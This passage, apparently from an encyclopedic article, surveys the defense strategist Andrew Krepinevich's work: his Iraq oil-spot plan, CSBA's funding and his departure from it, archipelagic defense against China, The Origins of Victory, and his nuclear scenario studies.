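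The fullest available version of the plan is *The War in Iraq*, a study Krepinevich (2005) wrote for ONA that November. He judged 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces fairly secure and gave them priority for security and reconstruction. The oil-spot offensives would come next, and he thought Baghdad and Mosul were good places to start.

In the study, Krepinevich also recommended a significant cut in American forces. He argued that the United States needed to keep the support of the Iraqi people, the American public and its own soldiers, while the insurgents could win by destroying the support of any one of them. Sending more troops might protect more Iraqis, but it would also make the war less popular at home and return tired soldiers to Iraq more often. He wrote that commanders could instead free up troops by ending most large sweeps, placing more American soldiers inside Iraqi units, and keeping the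 best American generals in Iraq rather than rotating them home.

The political half of the plan was a "grand bargain" among the Kurds and those Sunni and Shiite Arabs who preferred a united Iraq to civil war. Krepinevich thought all three groups might accept a long-term American presence as protection against one another and against Iran.

Krepinevich put the cost of the strategy at hundreds of billions of dollars, and NOSI's *Geopolitics / Iraq* (2005) noted that it would take at least a decade. It would also mean more American casualties in the short term, according to POGO's *Oil Spots or Casualty Counts*, which otherwise described the plan as a very good way forward.

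### Influence and the surge

The columnist David Brooks reported in *To Win in Iraq We Need a Strategy* that officials were soon discussing the essay in the Pentagon, the CIA, the Baghdad embassy and the vice president's office. Khalilzad took an early version to Baghdad, where his staff and that of the American commander, General George Casey, used it as a starting point for a strategy review in summer 2005. An adviser to Khalilzad told Krepinevich that they were going to adopt the approach. Krepinevich is the main source for this part, though his dealings with Khalilzad make it plausible. That autumn he also joined the working group behind a Brookings Institution report on Iraq by Pollack (2006).

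But the idea was not his alone. Brooks called it "hardly new" and cited the British campaign in Malaya in the 1950s. Two other analysts had proposed the same approach for Iraq in 2003, Kenneth Pollack had recommended it to the Senate in July 2005, and dozens of mid-level officers in Iraq supported it. The historian William Polk was less friendly and compared it to tactics the Americans had already tried in Vietnam. Cole (2005) published Polk's sarcastic reply in *Another Winning Formula for Iraq*.

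The first serious attempt came in Baghdad in 2006 and failed. As Krepinevich described it to Frontline, American troops cleared one neighborhood and then moved on to the next. The Iraqi government held back brigades it had promised, and the police who were supposed to hold the cleared areas were corrupt and often sectarian. The government also kept the Americans out of Sadr City, a district of about two million people controlled by a Shiite militia.

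In January 2007 President Bush announced the "surge", which sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq under General David Petraeus. Like the oil-spot strategy, it put protecting Iraqis first. Baghdad was the priority, and soldiers moved into small posts in the neighborhoods and stayed there. But the surge depended on extra troops, and Krepinevich had recommended a cut. That month he called the plan attractive in principle but its risks "formidable". He was particularly surprised that Bush was replacing the ambassador and the three most senior commanders all at once, although he thought Petraeus was about the best general available.

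Violence fell sharply from the second half of 2007. The new tactics probably helped, as did many Sunni tribes' decision to turn against al-Qaeda and work with the Americans. These were local deals, and the national grand bargain never came. The last American troops left in December 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul. Krepinevich had said in 2007 that 30,000 to 40,000 Americans would have to stay indefinitely, because otherwise Iraqis would prepare for the civil war they expected after the Americans left. The events of 2014 fit this warning, though the war in neighboring Syria was also a major cause.

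Krepinevich can reasonably claim to have put a familiar approach into a form that senior officials read and discussed when the war was going badly. There is much less evidence that the surge depended on him. Petraeus had studied counterinsurgency for decades and supervised a new Army manual on it in 2006.

### Biddle's objection

Stephen Biddle, the political scientist who also rejects the idea of military revolutions, thought the whole debate over Iraq wrongly relied on Vietnam as a model. He made the case in "Seeing Baghdad, Thinking Saigon", a March 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and The Wilson Quarterly's *It's Not Vietnam!* summarizes his argument. In Vietnam, Biddle wrote, the government and the insurgents were competing for people who could go either way, so better security and government might win them over. Iraq, he argued, was sliding into a civil war between communities whose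 loyalties were already fixed, and better services such as trash collection would not persuade a Sunni family afraid of Shiite militias to change sides.

Biddle therefore argued that building up the Iraqi army could make matters worse, because Sunnis saw it as "a Shiite-Kurdish militia on steroids". He wanted a power-sharing agreement first and a strong army afterward. To get the agreement, he thought Washington should threaten the Sunnis with a well-armed Shiite and Kurdish force, and the Shiites and Kurds with an American withdrawal or even American support for the Sunnis.

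Krepinevich's grand bargain was an attempt to deal with the divisions among Iraqis. He and Biddle disagreed mainly about timing. Krepinevich wanted to expand the Iraqi forces while diplomats worked on the bargain, and Biddle thought this would wreck the bargain. The failure in Baghdad in 2006 supports Biddle, since Krepinevich himself blamed it partly on sectarian police and a government that protected a Shiite militia. The evidence from 2007 is mixed. American troops got better intelligence from Iraqis they protected, as Krepinevich had predicted, but much of the help came from Sunni groups that had changed sides to protect themselves, which is closer to Biddle's account of the war.

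### 7 Deadly Scenarios and the China problem

While Washington focused mostly on Iraq, CSBA was running war games about China. They showed that Chinese missiles could threaten the bases, ports and ships the United States would need in a war in the western Pacific. Analysts call this an anti-access/area-denial strategy because it aims to keep enemy forces out of a region or stop them from moving freely within it.

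Krepinevich brought such problems to general readers in *7 Deadly Scenarios* (2009). The book uses scenario-based planning, which tests plans against several plausible futures without predicting which will occur. Its seven stories include the collapse of Pakistan, nuclear terrorism in American cities and a pandemic.

In the scenario about China, economic trouble pushes the country's leaders toward nationalism, and they blockade Taiwan. They do not need to invade, because the island depends on trade by sea. The usual ways for an American president to break the blockade are risky. Aircraft carriers would have to sail within range of Chinese missiles to use their planes. Land-based fighters would need airfields in Japan that missiles can also reach. Waiting is safer for American forces, but Taiwan grows weaker every week.

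A planner can use the story to test a budget. Short-range fighters are of little use if their airfields are out of action, while submarines, long-range bombers and better-protected bases keep their value. But the author of a written scenario chooses the moves for both sides and can make almost any plan fail. War games reduce this problem because the players can surprise the designers, although the designers still decide how well each weapon works.

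In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Navy and the Air Force to develop a joint answer to the problem. In 2010 Krepinevich and three colleagues published CSBA's own version, *AirSea Battle*. The paper proposed that American forces first survive the opening attack, then blind China's sensors and networks, and then destroy its long-range missile forces. In a long war, the Navy would also stop China's trade from a distance. CSBA acknowledges that the proposal led to debate about escalation, a serious concern because many of the targets would be in mainland China, which has nuclear weapons.

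### The Last Warrior

In *The Last Warrior* (2015), Krepinevich and Barry Watts wrote an intellectual biography of Andrew Marshall, from his early years at RAND through his four decades at the Office of Net Assessment. One of its main examples is Marshall's long dispute with the CIA over how much of the Soviet economy went to the armed forces. Marshall thought the CIA's figure was far too low. If he was right, the Soviet Union was straining to keep up, and the United States could add to the strain by choosing weapons that were expensive to counter. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate.

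Both authors had worked for Marshall and admired him, and his office had been one of CSBA's largest funders. They understood his methods and could explain assessments that few outsiders had seen, but they were poorly placed to judge how much influence his office had. Much of its work was still secret, so readers could not easily check the authors' judgment.

### Funding, departure and independence

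ONA had provided about 40 percent of CSBA's annual revenue, according to a 2012 Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *Shake-Up Underway at Prominent Washington Think Tank*. CSBA's work for ONA then declined. Its grants and contributions fell from $4.6 million in 2011 to $2.6 million in 2013, but its income from corporate consulting rose from $257,294 to nearly $2.2 million, replacing almost all of the lost money. People who knew about the contracts told Defense One that much of the consulting was for one major defense company, which they did not name.

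Krepinevich announced in July 2015 that he would step down the following March. In a CSBA statement (2015), he said he wanted more time for "thinking and writing about defense policy and strategy". Defense One linked his departure to the fall in government grants but did not report that anyone had forced him out. The budget analyst Todd Harrison was leaving at the same time. The two explanations for Krepinevich's departure are compatible, since Marshall had retired in January 2015 and a president who has to replace his main source of funds has less time to write. Thomas Mahnken, a strategy scholar and former Pentagon official, succeeded Krepinevich in March 2016.

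Defense One also reported that Krepinevich earned $828,553 in 2013 and his deputy, Jim Thomas, $644,351. Together they received more than a quarter of the revenue of CSBA, which had about 15 employees.

CSBA describes its work as "independent and rigorous" and publishes a list of its sponsors. The current list covers the past five years and includes ONA, the Air Force, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense ministries of Japan and Taiwan, and weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The list helps readers look for conflicts of interest, but it does not show how much each sponsor paid or which studies the money supported.

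Krepinevich's record gives some reason to trust his independence. He questioned the services' plans for new ships and aircraft in 1997, and in 2005 he told the Pentagon, in a study it had paid for, that its approach in Iraq was not working. The consulting for a weapons maker is a more ordinary concern, because CSBA was also recommending which kinds of weapons the Pentagon should buy. ONA's funding is a different concern, because Marshall's office paid for research by a man it had trained, on questions it considered important. When CSBA and ONA agreed about the future of war, their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate institutions would have been.

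## The Hudson Institute and later work, 2016 to 2026

Since leaving CSBA in March 2016, Krepinevich has worked mostly on how to keep China from seizing or intimidating the islands off its coast, and on how to deter nuclear war once three countries have large arsenals. He also published *The Origins of Victory* (2023), a long study of how armed forces bring about military revolutions.

### Posts and panels

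Krepinevich became president of Solarium LLC, a defense consulting firm, and for a time stayed affiliated with CSBA as a distinguished senior fellow. By September 2023 he was also a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington policy institute, according to the biography in his *Archipelagic Defense 2.0* (2023).

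He continued to advise the government from outside. He sat on the commission Congress created to review the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, and he served on the Army Science Board and an advisory board for the Army's special operations command. When he left CSBA, he already belonged to the Executive Panel, which advises the head of the Navy, and CNAS lists him as the panel's chairman. His 2023 biography lists the chairmanship as past service, so it had probably ended by then.

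Krepinevich's clearest current affiliation is with the Hudson Institute, which lists him as a senior fellow and published his latest study in January 2026. His connection with CNAS lasted at least until 2025, when his defense of ONA appeared on its site.

### Archipelagic defense

AirSea Battle, CSBA's 2010 answer to China's missiles, relied heavily on striking targets in mainland China. Five years later, in the *Foreign Affairs* article *How to Deter China*, Krepinevich (2015) proposed a more defensive approach. He preferred deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker beforehand that the attack will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens air strikes or a blockade afterward. To achieve denial, he proposed "archipelagic defense", a set of linked defenses along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

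The proposal starts from Chinese doctrine, under which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), must control the air, the sea and the flow of information before they can mount a major offensive. The defenders therefore only have to prevent China from gaining that control, without gaining it themselves. Krepinevich gave much of that job to armies.

The smaller allies would use simple, mobile, short-range interceptors against aircraft, while the United States and Japan would operate longer-range systems. Soldiers would fire anti-ship missiles from mobile launchers on the islands. They would also use rockets, helicopters or barges to lay mines near the straits that lead to the open ocean. Nearby missile batteries would make it dangerous for Chinese ships to clear the mines. Acoustic sensors on the seabed would detect submarines, and coastal artillery would fire rocket-launched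 torpedoes to make them turn back.

American communications depended on satellites and drones that China could attack, so Krepinevich wanted fiber-optic cables buried along the chain. If Chinese troops landed anyway, small local units with American advisers would fight them as guerrillas, using guided mortars, rockets and antiaircraft missiles. One of his models was Hezbollah, which held off the Israeli army for a month in 2006.

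Unlike ships and planes, ground forces in this role do not have to return to a distant base to rearm, and they can store more munitions in bunkers than the largest bomber or warship can carry. They also free aircraft and ships for other work, which matters because the PLA can gather its forces against one island much faster than the scattered allies can respond.

In *How To Implement The National Defense Strategy In Pacific*, Krepinevich (2018) proposed a three-layer defense of islands in the Pacific. Ground forces would dig in on the islands before a war, since reinforcements might not get through once it began. Aircraft and ships would form a mobile reserve and move to whichever island came under attack. Long-range bombers, submarines with cruise missiles, and Cyber Command would form a second reserve that could act from much farther away.

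Krepinevich's *Archipelagic Defense* (2017), a study funded by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, called for a coalition built around Japan and the United States. Japan could largely defend its own islands, but the Philippines would need more American help. He estimated that the two main allies might have to spend 15 to 20 percent more on defense, or 4 to 4.5 percent of GDP for the United States and up to 1.2 percent for Japan. Japan has since gone well beyond that figure, after deciding in 2022 to aim for 2 percent. The 2023 edition expanded the plan by adding Australia to the core of the coalition and recommending that American forces eventually be stationed permanently along the island chain.

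Krepinevich also changed his view of Taiwan's role. In 2015 he expected Taiwan to manage with little or no American assistance, because Washington has no diplomatic relations with it. In 2017 he considered its participation essential and wanted American advisers to support its irregular forces in wartime.

The main objection, *The Real Challenge in the Pacific* (2015), appeared in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. It agreed that a denial strategy made sense against a worst case but argued that Krepinevich had misread China. It described Chinese leaders as trying to make their country less vulnerable and taking opportunities as they arose, with no grand plan to dominate the region. It warned that an American effort to stay predominant would frighten them into an arms race. It called for both countries to accept a balance in which neither could be sure of winning a war near China's coast,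 along with agreements on Taiwan, Korea and the disputed seas.

The military part of this alternative, "mutual denial", would give each side enough missiles and other defenses to stop an offensive by the other, which is close to archipelagic defense. The disagreement is mostly about the accompanying policies. The reply proposed limiting American arms sales to Taiwan and promising to keep American troops off the island. Krepinevich's later versions take the opposite approach and also call for the ability to hit military and economic targets deep inside China, which brings back much of the risk of escalation that troubled critics of AirSea Battle.

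Events since 2015 do not settle whether Krepinevich or his critic read China correctly. In the reply, the critic hoped Beijing would keep its nuclear force small, and Beijing has instead begun a large expansion. That fits Krepinevich's picture of an ambitious power, but it also fits a warning about arms races. In his later work for Hudson, Krepinevich attributes the buildup partly to Chinese fear of American precision and cyber attacks, which is close to what his critic argued.

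Other strategists took up the proposal. Taiwan's defense ministry published a Chinese translation of the 2015 article that June, and *Toward a Western Pacific Defense Concept*, a chapter from the American Enterprise Institute, builds on work by Krepinevich and CSBA. American deployments have also moved in this direction. In 2015, a treaty with Russia barred the United States from having land-based intermediate-range missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, and in April 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for such missiles to the northern Philippines. The deployment closely resembles his plan, but the Army and the Marines had their own reasons for wanting these weapons and may not have got the idea from him.

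### The Origins of Victory

*The Origins of Victory* returns to the subject of the 1992 paper. Krepinevich argues that the revolution he described then has matured and that the United States has lost its near monopoly on it. Citing figures from the book, the historian Richard Overy writes in his review, *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024), that the small share of American bombs and missiles that were guided did some 85 percent of the damage in the 1991 Gulf War. China and Russia studied the result and built reconnaissance-strike complexes of their own.

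Krepinevich thinks another revolution may be starting, and that the first military to identify it will have a large advantage. *Disruptive Military Innovation and the Fate of Great Powers*, New America's notice for his talk on the book, lists artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, quantum computing and additive manufacturing (3D printing) among the technologies behind this possible revolution. The book also covers hypersonic missiles, cyberwar and war in space.

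Krepinevich treats artificial intelligence as one of many new military technologies. He describes China's experiments with it alongside its work on other new weapons, and he reports Vladimir Putin's view that the first state to adopt AI for military purposes "will rule the world". Overy finds Putin's prediction unlikely. By Krepinevich's definition, AI alone would not produce a military revolution, because an armed force would also need new operational concepts and a new organization to use it.

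In the second half of the book, Krepinevich looks for the causes of success in four cases: the Royal Navy before the First World War, the German army's use of tanks and aircraft, the US Navy's carriers, and the US Air Force's move to precision weapons after Vietnam. The Royal Navy case is the least familiar. Graham Todd, a retired Air Force lawyer who works for the command that runs America's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, describes it in detail in his *Guest Book Review*.

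Admiral Jackie Fisher took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, when Britain had a worldwide empire to protect, more naval rivals than before and a tight budget. The navy had traditionally kept ships everywhere. Fisher saw that it could use wireless telegraphy to collect reports from around the world almost as events happened, and then send a smaller number of fast, heavily armed cruisers where they were needed. He also backed submarines, which could hide and attack with torpedoes, and destroyers to hunt the enemy's submarines. He cared much less about armor because he thought speed protected a ship by letting it choose when and where to fight and "hit the other fellow in the eye first".

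Fisher's other idea was "plunging", which meant waiting until a rival had started building its ships and could no longer change the design, then quickly building something 50 percent better. Krepinevich calls this a second-move advantage. It let Britain avoid spending money on designs that might soon be obsolete, but it worked only because British shipyards were fast and the government could find the money. Todd asks whether the United States could rebuild its industry in time to do the same. China now builds far more ships than the United States does, so it would be more likely to have a second-move advantage at sea.

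Krepinevich draws several conditions for success from the four cases. The most important is a guiding vision, a clear idea of the force's purpose and how it could achieve it better. Another is a leader who stays long enough to complete the change. Admiral William Moffett ran the US Navy's aviation bureau for twelve years, and General Wilbur Creech led the Air Force's Tactical Air Command for six. A force also needs new ways to measure its effectiveness. The Air Force, for example, stopped counting the planes in a raid and began counting the weapons it could put on targets.

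Krepinevich finds that current American efforts show "few, if any" of the characteristics of the militaries that succeeded. He blames the Pentagon above all for failing over two decades to define the problems it must solve and produce operational concepts for them. One of the four problems he sets is how to protect the sea, air and other routes between the United States and its allies without using nuclear weapons.

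Four successes cannot establish what causes success, because militaries that failed may have had the same conditions. Overy has doubts about the cases themselves. Fisher's battleships strengthened a navy that was already dominant, and their main test, at Jutland in 1916, was indecisive. Germany's lead in armored warfare was brief, and its guided missiles and rockets did not prevent its defeat later in the war. The US Navy's carriers followed a Japanese example. Overy adds that success depended on producing the new weapons in large numbers, a point he takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

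Overy also complains that Krepinevich is "not quite clear" whether the newest technologies are another revolution or only extend the present one. Krepinevich had been somewhat clearer in *Archipelagic Defense 2.0*, where he treated them as the start of a separate revolution. But he did not explain how to tell a new revolution from an extension of the current one, so his forecast is hard to check.

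The more serious criticism is based on recent wars. Krepinevich considers speed and surprise essential to success in precision warfare. Russia attacked Ukraine with drones and hypersonic missiles, but the war soon became a slow struggle of infantry, artillery and tanks. Overy writes that calling Israel's strikes in Gaza precise was at best a euphemism when 44,000 people had died. By the end of 2024, precision weapons had not brought a quick result or a clear victory in either war.

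The war in Ukraine weakens the book's expectation of speed more than the rest of its argument. If both sides can find and hit what they see, neither can easily gather forces for a breakthrough, and the 1992 paper had already described such a contest between hiders and finders. The war in Gaza shows that accurate weapons still cause enormous destruction when an army uses them against an enemy in a crowded city, but the book was never mainly about that kind of war. Diplomatic Courier's *Targeting Victory in a Time of Change* notes that Krepinevich keeps largely to conventional war and calls the limit sensible. The choice is striking because his earlier book *The Army and Vietnam* dealt with counterinsurgency.

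Todd otherwise admired the book but thought Krepinevich had given too little weight to distance in the Pacific. Todd prefers long-range aircraft flying from safer bases to short-range fighters flying from bases near China, though he works for the bomber command and admits his bias. In *Book Review* (2023), written for the Army War College, the Pentagon analyst Zachery Tyson Brown highlighted the book's question of whether new technologies can fit into existing military structures or need entirely new ones. His description of the book as "an insightful exploration" appears in its publicity.

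### Nuclear forces and three great powers

Krepinevich had begun a separate line of work on nuclear weapons before he left CSBA. In *Rethinking Armageddon*, Krepinevich and Cohn (2016) used five scenarios to examine what they called the Second Nuclear Age, in which several countries have nuclear weapons and cyber or precision attacks can do some of the same damage. In the scenarios, America's allies wanted incompatible kinds of reassurance. After a North Korean attack, for example, Japan wanted a much stronger response than South Korea did.

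They also described a "haystack" attack. A country with many missiles but few nuclear warheads could fire a large salvo in which only a few missiles were nuclear. The defender could not tell which ones and would have to try to intercept them all.

At Hudson he turned to the great powers. His first study there, *Modernizing the Nuclear Triad*, supported replacing America's aging land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. In the second, a net assessment titled *Beyond the Nuclear Balance*, he judged the existing balance satisfactory but expected it to shift against the United States over the next decade or so, mainly because of China. China's arsenal was about a tenth the size of the American or Russian arsenal, but he expected it to match them by the mid-2030s.

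A nuclear balance among three equal powers is harder to keep stable than one between two. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads. If China had the same number, the United States would face 3,100 warheads. It could build more, but if each of the three insisted on matching the other two combined, no set of numbers above zero would satisfy them all.

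Krepinevich suggested that a "World of Low Numbers" might encourage India, Japan or South Korea to seek an equal arsenal, since they would need relatively few weapons. If China and the United States each had 10,000 and Russia stayed near 1,550, there would again be two leading nuclear powers, and few other countries could afford to join them. He raised this as a theoretical possibility, and he doubted that America's run-down nuclear industry could keep up in such a race.

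The third study, *Lighting the Path Ahead* (2026), explores these futures through scenario-based planning, the method Krepinevich used in *7 Deadly Scenarios*. He based it on the assumptions that China, Russia and the United States will become the three main nuclear powers and that the US government's finances will get substantially worse. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with archipelagic defense, which requires a larger defense budget.

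A bridge scenario covers 2025 to 2035. The three countries stay near New START levels, but China and Russia can gain an advantage by building shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the limits do not cover. American promises to protect allies with nuclear weapons become less believable. Six further scenarios follow:

| Date | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2038 | The Missiles of April | The United States and China face each other in a nuclear crisis in which China has more nuclear forces nearby |
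| February 2041 | India-Pakistan: The Long Road to War | A crisis with India leads Pakistan to mobilize its nuclear forces |
| February 2041 | The Fear of Being a Poor Second | India strikes Pakistan first with nuclear weapons, and succeeds |
| February 2041 | Mobilization Race | India mobilizes instead, and China, Russia and the United States follow |
| May 2039 | Crossing the Firebreak | China uses several dozen very small nuclear weapons and electromagnetic pulse weapons in an attempt to seize Taiwan |
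| November 2036 | Breakout: A World of Large Numbers | China keeps building until it has an arsenal of Cold War size |

The South Asian scenarios begin with Pakistan putting its nuclear forces on alert during a crisis. In one version, India attacks before those forces are ready, which ends the tradition of not using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. In the other, India puts its own forces on alert, and the three great powers begin to do the same.

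The second ending may not lead to nuclear war at once, but it is also dangerous because the great powers, with their different mixes of missiles, submarines and bombers, reach full alert at different speeds. The balance among them can swing from one day to the next, and leaders may feel they have lost control of events.

If the crisis lasts for weeks or months, the race becomes what Krepinevich calls a "marathon". *Beyond the Nuclear Balance* suggests the United States would do badly in it. More of its warheads are on submarines, which need long periods of maintenance, while Russia and China rely more on land-based missiles.

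"Crossing the Firebreak" is the hardest scenario for his own plans in the Pacific, which rely on troops dug in on islands to defend against conventional attack. He had earlier argued in *The Big One* that a long war between China and an American-led coalition could stay non-nuclear, because both sides would still fear destruction after the fighting started. The scenario does not contradict that argument, since it is not a prediction. He says the six scenarios are for diagnosis and do not recommend particular forces, yet he also calls the current American modernization plan "outdated and inadequate". All six describe dangers, so they work better as a warning than as a test of that judgment.

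In the study, Krepinevich expected New START's limits to last until the mid-2030s, either in a treaty or because the countries kept to them anyway. That forecast soon looked less certain. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, only weeks after the study came out, and its terms did not allow another extension. The limits could still hold informally, as he had allowed, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and has plenty of stored warheads it could add to its missiles. In *Beyond the Nuclear Balance*, he had thought that current trends pointed toward a world of large nuclear arsenals.
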